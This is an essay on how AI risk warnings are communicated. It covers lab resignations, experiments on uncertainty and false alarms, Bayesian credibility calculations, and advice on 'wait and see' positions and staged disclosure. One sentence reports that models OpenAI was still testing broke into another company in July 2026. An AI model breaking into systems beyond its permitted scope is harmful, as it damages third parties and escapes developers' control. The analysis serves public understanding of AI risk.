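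The reaction inside Anthropic was more informative than the resignation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction this decade at over 10%. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan for continuing to build. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that the dispute was never about the facts. That seems mostly right, since Coxon and Amodei agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether a company that believes this should keep building.

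Hubinger gives a probability, 10%, while the official documents give none. His figure is a personal judgement rather than the result of a test, and it concerns losing control of future AI, which is a different danger from the spread of a hacking model.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on how companies describe risk, because he led the writing of its safety reports. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he worked on 12 launches over three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch left OpenAI too little room for care. He told NPR that the culture there was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening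 its safety and security practices.

Resigning is a sacrifice, so Coxon and Robinson are probably sincere. But their views are a poor guide to what most employees think, because people who are satisfied with their company's safety work don't resign and publish essays explaining why. Some worried employees will also keep quiet. Shortly before Robinson's essay, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to his departure, but such news may discourage others from speaking up.

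Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in much the same way, and the worst it expected from that model was a flood of fake news and spam. In the July 2026 failure, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company.

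## How do people respond to uncertain warnings and false alarms?

People usually accept uncertainty given as a range of numbers, but lose more trust when a speaker just says a figure might be wrong. Repeated false alarms also reduce trust, at least in the laboratory, but results from field studies differ on how much this changes what people do. Most of the evidence comes from official statistics, climate science and weather forecasts. Experiments on AI warnings have mainly tested which dangers worry people, and much less often how uncertainty affects trust.

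### Ranges and vague doubts

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of telling people that a published figure might be wrong, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave a single figure for the number of unemployed, 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

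On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figures was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The drop for the range could have been chance, but the drop for the verbal statement was too large to be explained that way. Readers who saw the verbal statement also trusted the report's writers slightly less, while those who saw the range did not.

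Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely lowered trust in its source. An explicit verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the second experiment, readers found the figure about equally uncertain whether the range was half its original width or double, so they may not have paid much attention to the numbers. If so, the range probably didn't reassure them by showing how far wrong the figure could be.

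Small changes in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "±99,000" after the figure lowered trust by about half a point, but spelling out the same range, from 17,000 to 215,000, made no significant difference. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect because readers didn't notice that it meant the figure was uncertain.

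Giving a range did not detectably reduce trust outside the laboratory either. The BBC let the researchers vary a live news story in October 2019, and 1,531 readers answered questions about it. Those who read that unemployment was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a larger experiment, which used COVID-19 figures and had 10,519 participants. A range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but had no effect on trust in the source.

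Individual reactions vary around these averages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which stating the risk as a range made the government seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

### Dangers with no stated limit

Warnings about AI are mostly about the future, so research on climate predictions is a closer comparison than an unemployment figure, which describes the present and could in principle be checked by counting everyone. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues with 1,174 American adults. One group read only that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet in the next century. A second group also read a worst case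 of 7 feet, and a third group read the estimate with both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways".

Giving the full range, with both the best and the worst case, raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving the best estimate alone. Giving only the worst case did not significantly raise trust. When the storm surge sentence followed the full range, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than with the best estimate alone. Giesbrecht, in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, compares all six combinations and notes that the storm surge sentence did harm only when it followed the full range. Perhaps readers felt that the scientists had given them limits and then withdrawn them.

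The exact percentages deserve little weight. Each of the six messages had only about 200 readers, so the margin of error in a simple comparison of two messages could be as large as 10 percentage points. But if the pattern is real, it is bad news for developers. When OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical hacking capability in Astra, it described a danger with no stated limit, much like the storm surge. It could hardly have given an honest best and worst case, because nobody knows how to put an upper bound on what a model can do.

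### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, gives fixed meanings to seven phrases about likelihood. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and two colleagues tested how people understood sentences containing these phrases in the panel's 2007 report. He and other colleagues later repeated the work with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages.

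Readers nearly everywhere interpreted the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University reports that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Americans' readings also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the numbers next to the words helped, especially for the most extreme phrases, where it doubled the share of readers who understood them as the panel meant. Budescu (2016) proposed that the panel always print the numbers and narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

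Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" may worry people more than they meant to, and someone who calls an increase in hacking "very likely" may worry people less than they meant to. The problem is worse in official writing on AI, because "plausible" and "cannot rule out" have no agreed range of probabilities.

### False alarms in the laboratory

Sensible warnings will include many false alarms. Suppose salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night costs $5,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, so the town should salt on many nights when the roads won't freeze.

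In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave this problem to students at the University of Washington and analysed the choices of 354 of them. Each student managed the roads for 60 winter nights, 18 of which fell below freezing. Most saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how high the chance of a freeze had to be before the program advised salting. In the table, trust is on a six-point scale, and a compliance score of 1.10 means students made the recommended choice 10% more often than students who got no advice.

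| Program advises salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the most alarmist program least and mostly ignored it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* relays LeClerc and Joslyn's claim that this was the first significant, though moderate, "cry wolf" effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. But the program that gave the fewest false alarms had no influence on the students' choices, probably because it missed most of the freezes. Students who got its advice still said they trusted it most, so a survey about trust would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

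Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better than reducing false alarms. When the program advised salting at a 20% chance of a freeze, adding the probability made students more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. Raising the threshold to 30% instead, to reduce false alarms, had no significant effect on either. A student who knows the chance of a freeze was 25% can see that a mild night doesn't prove the advice wrong.

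Probabilities can also make people complacent. In an earlier version of the task, students who saw that the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only the temperature, although salting was worthwhile at those odds. About 20% apparently sounded too low to act on, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe might sound even less worth acting on. Students in that experiment who began with a run of bad forecasts also did not regain trust when the forecasts improved.

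### False alarms in the field

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which gives researchers plenty of data, but they agree on little. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found in a regional survey that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter.

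JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) got a different result from surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents didn't know the rate and overestimated how accurate the warnings were. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

These findings are hard to reconcile. If residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, it is unclear how the rate could affect their behaviour. Areas with many false alarms may have more deaths for some other reason, such as flimsier housing. But what people tell a survey may differ from what they do when the siren sounds. Evidence from hurricanes suggests that people tolerate some false alarms. Most people who evacuate unnecessarily say they would do so again, and some researchers think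 that those who stay behind are influenced more by their own judgement of the risk than by past false alarms.

Repeated false alarms can still lead nearly everyone to ignore a warning system. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure malfunctioned and went off several times when there was no danger. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". False tornado warnings are different because they usually follow a real storm that people can see.

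### How far a quiet record should lower trust

Suppose someone warns that an event has a 20% chance of happening. An observer gives even odds that this figure is accurate or that the true chance is only 2%. The warner gives five such warnings about separate dangers, and nothing happens. The chance of this record is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, if the warner is accurate, and $0.98^5$, or about 90%, if the true chance is 2%. The observer's confidence in the warner should therefore fall from 50% to

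$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^5}{0.5 \times 0.8^5 + 0.5 \times 0.98^5} = \frac{0.328}{0.328 + 0.904} \approx 27\%.$$

That is a substantial drop, but an accurate warner would have the same record a third of the time. If the sixth warning came true, the observer's confidence should rise to 78%, because the event was ten times as likely if the warner was right. That one event would raise the observer's confidence by more than the five warnings with no event had lowered it.

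The absence of a predicted event is stronger evidence against a warning that gave it a higher probability. The table repeats the calculation for other stated probabilities, comparing each with a probability one-tenth as high.

| Stated probability | Chance that an accurate warner has five quiet warnings | Observer's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 49% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 27% |
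| 50% | 3% | 4% |

Someone who says that releasing a model would cause a disaster is at the bottom of this table or below it, and can lose most of their credibility within a few years. Someone who warns of a 1% chance of catastrophe loses almost none, but listeners have no practical way to check the claim. Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% this decade is a single prediction, so a decade without a catastrophe would be little evidence about his judgement.

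The observer might have good reason to act even after losing confidence. At 27% confidence, the chance of the event is $0.27 \times 20\% + 0.73 \times 2\%$, or about 7%, down from 11% at the start. A precaution is still worth taking if its burden is 5% of the harm it would prevent.

The calculation treats the five warnings as separate tests. But if five companies warn about the same kind of model in the same month and no harm follows within a year, that counts as roughly one failure. Listeners may count it as five, or hold one company's supposed false alarm, such as the one about GPT-2, against everyone who warns about AI.

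### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A warning can also seem false because people listened to it. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing programs that stored years as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided that experts had invented the danger. People often call this effect the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined that phrase for measures that help a population a lot but each person in it very little.

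An observer should learn less from the absence of events when warnings lead people to prevent them. Suppose the five warnings at 20% led people to take precautions that stopped three-quarters of the events. An event would then follow an accurate warning only 5% of the time, and a warning that should have been 2% only 0.5% of the time. The observer's confidence that the warnings were accurate should fall to 44% instead of 27%.

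Someone who gives bad warnings can claim after every quiet year that the warning worked. We can check that claim by looking at places that prepared less. Italy did much less than the United States to fix the Year 2000 computer bug and also had few failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. It doesn't show that all of the spending was unnecessary, because Italians also used foreign software that its makers had already repaired.

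Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview raises the same difficulty, because the company's partners were fixing flaws during the months without a disaster. No count of attacks will include the ones those repairs prevented. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing organisations that patched early with similar ones that did not, or by attacking copies of the unpatched software with a model that criminals can now download. If these test attacks mostly failed, the warning would look exaggerated, even though the partners had acted on it.

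### Which AI dangers move people

Some critics say that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none.

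The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, their readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments measured opinions straight after people read a few headlines, so they can't show whether years of such coverage distract governments or newspapers.

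Extinction seems to be a poor theme for getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of messages run by people who work for campaign groups, found it the weakest theme among 1,063 respondents, and jobs and children the strongest. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned a similar experiment in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The finished trial, in March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults. On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

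Changing people's beliefs may be easier than getting them to act. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew the least beforehand changed their minds the most. But the audience had chosen to come, the survey had no comparison group, and nobody has reported whether the change lasted.

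Individual victims make a warning more persuasive. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was an invented one about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. The other stories came from real news reports. The result may help campaigners, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants public concern to match the evidence.

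It may matter less who gives the warning. In an experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages raised support for regulation, and that it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The experiment did not test a company's warning about its own product, where readers have more reason to suspect the messenger. Agreement among experts seems to help when the message is favourable. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. Experts disagree so much about AI's dangers that someone warning of them could rarely claim a consensus honestly.

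The closest evidence on uncertainty itself is about chatbots that give health information. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks lowered people's trust in the chatbots but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one. Some participants compared the messages with their own experience and found them unconvincing. Others became generally distrustful, whereas a useful warning would have helped them tell good answers from bad ones.

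### Concern and trust in 2026

Most Americans are already worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a separate October poll in which 64% agreed that AI is developing too fast.

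High concern in a poll is consistent with the experiments in which extinction was the weakest theme. Telling a pollster they are concerned takes people little effort, and they can worry about extinction while thinking they can do little about it.

It is less clear whether the year's warnings increased concern. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern in September, after Coxon's resignation. It also found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If that gap widens, people may judge a warning by which party it seems to help.

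People give AI companies little credit for warning them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Americans said they had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, and 45% said they had none. People may not trust politicians much more. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but didn't trust either party to do it. Many more people support safety rules than trust anyone who might write them, since 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

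Many people keep using AI anyway, some of them for health questions. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 adults surveyed in Britain in June deliberately limited their use of it. Their main reasons were privacy and security, which are closer to everyday experience than the dangers described in a system card.

### How much carries over from weather and climate

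Budescu's results probably apply best to warnings about AI. People in 24 countries misread the same phrases in much the same way, and there is no obvious reason they would read "very likely" more accurately in a sentence about hacking.

The findings on ranges are less certain to apply to AI companies, because people trust these companies so little to begin with. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness 5.28 out of 7, so they may have taken the range as a sign of care, whereas someone who already distrusts Anthropic might take a range as an excuse. The fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, which used migration figures, is mildly reassuring. People hostile to immigration trusted the numbers and the civil servants less from the start, but admitting uncertainty affected their trust about as much as everyone else's.

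Weather forecasters also get quick and clear feedback. The students learned each morning whether the road had frozen, while people still disagree about whether the hacks of October 2026 confirmed the April warnings. If people can't agree on what happened, whoever gave the warning may never build up a record of being right or wrong. People will usually assume that a weather service's false alarm was an honest mistake, because the service doesn't profit from its warnings. An AI company that profits from seeming powerful may not get the same benefit of the doubt. False alarms could therefore damage trust in AI warnings more than the weather studies suggest.

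How people respond to a warning depends a lot on whether they can act on it. A network manager who hears that attackers may soon exploit an unpatched flaw faces roughly the same choice as the students deciding whether to use salt: the precaution has a known cost, and ignoring the warning might cost far more. Most people who read about AI and extinction have no such choice. They can sign a petition or vote, but they won't soon learn whether it was worth doing.

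## What should someone who favours waiting tell the public?

Someone who favours waiting should tell the public what evidence would change their mind, who is looking for it, and what they will do if it appears. If they say only "we should wait and see", listeners will probably assume something more reassuring than the speaker can justify.

The phrase suggests that somebody is watching and that there will still be time to act. Doctors can often say it honestly. A man with low-risk prostate cancer may put off treatment and have regular blood tests and biopsies, and his doctor will recommend surgery or radiotherapy if the cancer grows. He knows what the doctor is looking for and when the next test is, and treatment will probably still work if the test finds something. But when a company publishes a model's weights, often nobody has arranged any tests, and nobody can later remove the model from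 other people's computers.

"Wait and see" also doesn't explain why the speaker wants to wait. They may think the danger is small, not know how large it is, or think a restriction would do more harm than the model. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Someone who believes that might reasonably oppose restrictions even after a serious attack, but then they aren't waiting for evidence and should give their actual reason.

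### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

"There is no evidence of harm" can mean that people looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Astral Codex Ten's *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* criticizes science reporters for using the same words for both. Early in the pandemic, reporters wrote that there was "no evidence" that the coronavirus spread between people, and it was soon spreading everywhere. Later they wrote that there was "no evidence" that vaccines had killed 45,000 people. The second claim had much better support, but a reader who remembered the first could not tell that from the wording.

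*The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) describes the same confusion during Britain's epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, which emerged in 1986. For years, officials said there was no evidence that people could catch it. This was accurate, but diseases of this type can incubate for decades, so nobody could have expected to see human cases yet. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had spread to people. Cummings thinks the public's dismay shows that many had taken "no evidence" to mean "safe", and the official inquiry called the risk communication flawed. The government had acted more cautiously than it spoke, banning the riskiest cattle tissues from human food in 1989.

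Cummings thinks it is reasonable to conclude that a claim is false for lack of evidence when researchers have searched thoroughly and had enough time to find some. Her example is scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. In 1987, after a 15-year study of the human disease in France and a review of the world's literature, researchers concluded that people don't catch scrapie. That conclusion was sound for sheep, but it then became the basis for assessing the risk from cattle and turned out to be a poor guide. People make a similar leap if they treat the absence of incidents with one AI model as evidence about a stronger one.

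Let $p$ be the probability that a model is causing serious harm, and $d$ the probability that investigators would have found the harm by now if it existed. If they have found nothing, the probability of harm falls to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 30% and investigators find no harm. The headline would be the same whether they had a 90% chance of finding the harm if it existed or only a 5% chance, but the probability would fall to 4% in the first case and only to 29% in the second.

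On 6 October 2026 Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" since Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. He was right, but the chance of detecting a change, $d$, was probably low, because the weights had been out for less than six weeks and misuse of a downloaded model is hard to see. Astral Codex Ten suggests adding the words "either way" when nobody has investigated, and that would have helped here. Describing the search is better still. "Testers attacked copies of ten hospital networks with this model and failed" is much more informative than "there is no evidence that this model threatens hospitals".

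### What an honest waiting position has to include

A minister who decides not to restrict open-weight hacking models yet should first tell the public what evidence she is waiting for. It could be attacks, which can come only after criminals have a model, or test results, which outsiders can check sooner.

Someone who favours waiting should also tell the public who is collecting the evidence. AISI tests some open-weight models for hacking ability, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. If nobody is collecting the evidence she wants, she has to pay someone to start. A minister who asks for evidence but won't fund the people who could produce it has in effect already decided not to warn the public.

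Without a review date, someone who favours waiting can go on waiting whatever happens. The date should depend on how fast the capability is spreading, not on when the legislature next has time to debate it. If the National Cyber Security Centre is right that open-weight models will catch up with today's best closed ones during 2027, a review in 2028 would be too late for that generation of models.

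Finally, someone who favours waiting should say what she will do if the evidence appears, and whether that will still work by then. Saying in advance what she will do makes her position a conditional commitment.

 

Once the weights are public, the minister can only delay the next model or help defenders patch faster. Delaying the next model requires quick testing. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro almost five weeks after Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. Florian Brand, who hosts a podcast with Lambert, says developers increasingly keep a model to themselves for a few weeks before publishing the weights. The minister could act in those weeks, but only if testers get the model at the start and she has already decided which result would make her step in.

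### Two statements rewritten

Lambert's claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview is a good candidate for rewriting, because he has said himself that he should have been more specific. He also suggested where the line might be. He wrote that it is a fine line between technology companies having to work extra hard on security and "public infrastructure is actually going down". Applied to an open-weight release that did happen, a checkable version might read:

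> Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that can take over a small, undefended corporate network in about three out of ten attempts. I think there is a 10% chance that, by the end of 2027, attackers using an open-weight model will cut off electricity, water or emergency hospital care to at least 100,000 people for a day or more. I will count an attack if a national cybersecurity agency concludes that the model did most of the technical work. If such an attack happens, or if an open-weight model breaks into AISI's "Zero Energy" network in at least half its attempts, I will support making developers delay releasing the weights of stronger models until outside testers have finished testing them.

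The 10% is invented, and Lambert might choose a very different number. The second condition matters because K3.1 Pro never broke into that network, and a later model could break in before anyone is hurt.

Anthropic's April warning that the fallout from the spread of such models "could be severe" named economies, public safety and national security, but no event, date or probability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", as Uren reports. That is probably true, but it doesn't tell a hospital how worried to be. Someone more alarmed than Lambert could write:

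> Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. In about three attempts out of ten, it can take over a small corporate network that nobody is defending. I think there is a 40% chance that, by the end of 2027, attackers using an open-weight model will cut off electricity, water or emergency hospital care to at least 100,000 people for a day or more. I am 90% sure that, by the end of June 2027, investigators will have published at least ten cases in which an open-weight model carried out most of a break-in. If they haven't, I will stop asking governments to delay models no stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

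The alarmed speaker needs the second forecast because even they think a major attack probably won't happen, so a period without one wouldn't be a good reason to change their mind. But if they are 90% sure that ten cases will be published and only two are, they have misunderstood either what attackers are doing or how much investigators can see.

Both speakers gave a probability for the same major attack, 40% from the alarmed speaker and 10% from the calmer one, so the public can compare them. If the attack happens, someone who had no opinion beforehand should favour the alarmed speaker by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, they should favour the calmer one by 3 to 2, because the calmer speaker gave that outcome a 90% chance and the alarmed speaker gave it 60%.

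Any such definition leaves things out. Thousands of thefts from small firms would not count, though they could do more damage than one blackout. Requiring an agency to identify the model also favours the calmer speaker, because some attacks will not be traced to a model. These are good reasons to argue about the definition before either side knows which version will suit it.

### Do hedged warnings fail to move people?

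Neither of those statements would work as a protest slogan. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people". Some experimental evidence also supports blunt language. *Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) found that tentative explanations corrected people's misconceptions about health, but that assertive ones such as "this is proven" worked best.

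Those explanations described established science, though, so their assertive wording could be accurate. The same wording about an uncertain danger would mislead people. Admitting uncertainty also needn't lose the audience's trust. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports two British experiments in which balanced messages that disclosed uncertainties did not reduce trust. In other studies, giving numerical ranges has done little damage to trust.

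A speaker can also be uncertain about a danger but definite about what to do, as in "There's a one in ten chance of a serious attack, so install this update today." Many official warnings instead describe the danger in grave terms but give only vague advice, such as recommending that organisations be ready.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, thinks people who are worried about extinction make a related mistake. When an official asks how bad things look, they dwell on whether the risk is 25% or 90%, although they are confident that the companies' behaviour is reckless at either number. He recommends starting with what they are confident about. One commenter replied that he couldn't honestly say the race to build superintelligence "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it might make things much worse. He gave the example of the Iranian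 leftists who were sure the Shah had to go and didn't foresee what would replace him. Someone who favours waiting can have the same difficulty, and if so, "I don't yet know of a restriction that would help" is a better explanation than "there is no evidence".

Another commenter points out that people often hear they should worry about something unlikely because the consequences would be huge, and they learn to ignore that argument. Soares thinks people who believe the danger is substantial do a lot of damage by falling back on it. People who believe the danger is small should still say so, and accept that fewer listeners will act.

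### Does alarm use up credibility?

The other common objection to warning early is that nobody will listen the next time. The notes to Lambert's podcast link to an exchange with the policy writer Dean Ball about AI companies as the boy who cried wolf. Lambert had called the reaction to Mythos fearmongering in the title of Interconnects' April article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. But he conceded there that the case was more nuanced than earlier alarms, such as the one over GPT-4, where the risks had been more hypothetical. So at least one sceptic was still willing to consider a new warning on its merits.

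The objection is a good reason not to say that a disaster "would" follow. It is weaker against stating a probability of 10% or 20%, because several years without a disaster can be consistent with that estimate. People tend to forget that the objection also applies to reassurance. British officials lost a great deal of credibility by sounding calm about BSE. In the example of the two forecasts, one major attack would count against the calmer speaker more than the absence of an attack would count against the alarmed speaker.

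People can also lose credibility by playing a danger down. Soares worries about people who privately fear extinction but talk to politicians only about AI-assisted bioweapons because it sounds more respectable. If they come back a year later and say that everyone is on track to die, the politicians may wonder what else they left out.

### Choosing a message for its effect

That raises the question of whether advocates should say what they believe or what they think will work. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They said many people privately thought the development of human-level AI should stop but publicly endorsed much weaker measures, such as companies' voluntary safety policies. In their view, hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention.

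One reader objected that this isn't what most people mean by "lying", and that it isn't dishonest to support a second-best policy. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. I think the reader is right about policies, but Leahy and Alfour are right that people shouldn't mislead others about how dangerous they think something is. A legislator can decide for herself which bill is feasible, but she can't work out the risk if her advisers adjust their estimates to suit her.

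In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a conversation with Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong forum, someone working on AI policy in Washington said they had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took a person less seriously after they mentioned extinction. AI takeover also takes a long time to explain, so it was tempting to mention it briefly and move on to terrorists and hackers, which were real concerns too. But the policy worker also thought that officials don't take the fear of extinction seriously because the usual talk of balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound like someone who fears that everyone might die.

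Habryka sympathised with people who leave out what they have no time to explain, but much less with people who avoid direct questions. He also worried that the public might never trust a group again after finding out that it had concealed its beliefs and connections. It seems reasonable for advocates to choose which of their beliefs to discuss first, as long as they answer truthfully when someone asks how worried they are.

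It is much less clear whether candour also works better. Soares had advised the people drafting California's SB 1047 to say plainly that the bill was about extinction. One of them thought its failure showed that it was already too controversial, while Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the episode fits both views. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass. Soares recalled that he had thought so too, but had expected a stronger bill to improve the public conversation.

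Soares's best evidence is the response to a blunt book about extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise, which surprised even him. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and praising a book is much easier than voting for what it recommends.

These writers were mostly discussing people who sound calmer than they are. "Wait and see" is convenient for such people because it sounds responsible and commits them to nothing. If an official privately thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious attack but tells the public only that the government is monitoring the situation, the official has withheld an estimate that people could have used.

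### Telling people enough without helping attackers

The public needs details to judge a danger, and some of those details could help others reproduce it. Even learning that something is possible can encourage them to try. People who find software flaws have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and many now disclose what they know in stages.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix each one. Under the notice it sends (Google Project Zero, 2019), the details become public 30 days after the fix if users get one before the deadline, and at the deadline otherwise. The team's *90+30 policy* also allows a short grace period on request.

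| When a fix is available | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| Day 40 | Day 70 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 |
| No fix and no grace period | Day 90 |

In July 2025 the team added an earlier stage (Willis 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now tells the public which product is affected, who makes it, and when the deadline expires, but not what the flaw is. SecurityWeek reports that Google expects this to have no effect on attacks, but Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about it in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). Attackers do learn where to look, which may help them more now that AI models can search a product cheaply.

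Warnings about AI could copy the early notice. A developer or government can say what a model can do, who tested it, whose systems are at risk, what those people should do and when it will say more, without explaining how the model did it. Official warnings most often leave out the date. A software company knows that leaving a flaw unfixed won't keep it secret indefinitely. When Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged their cryptographic discoveries in December 2026, they said what they would withhold but gave no date for reviewing that decision.

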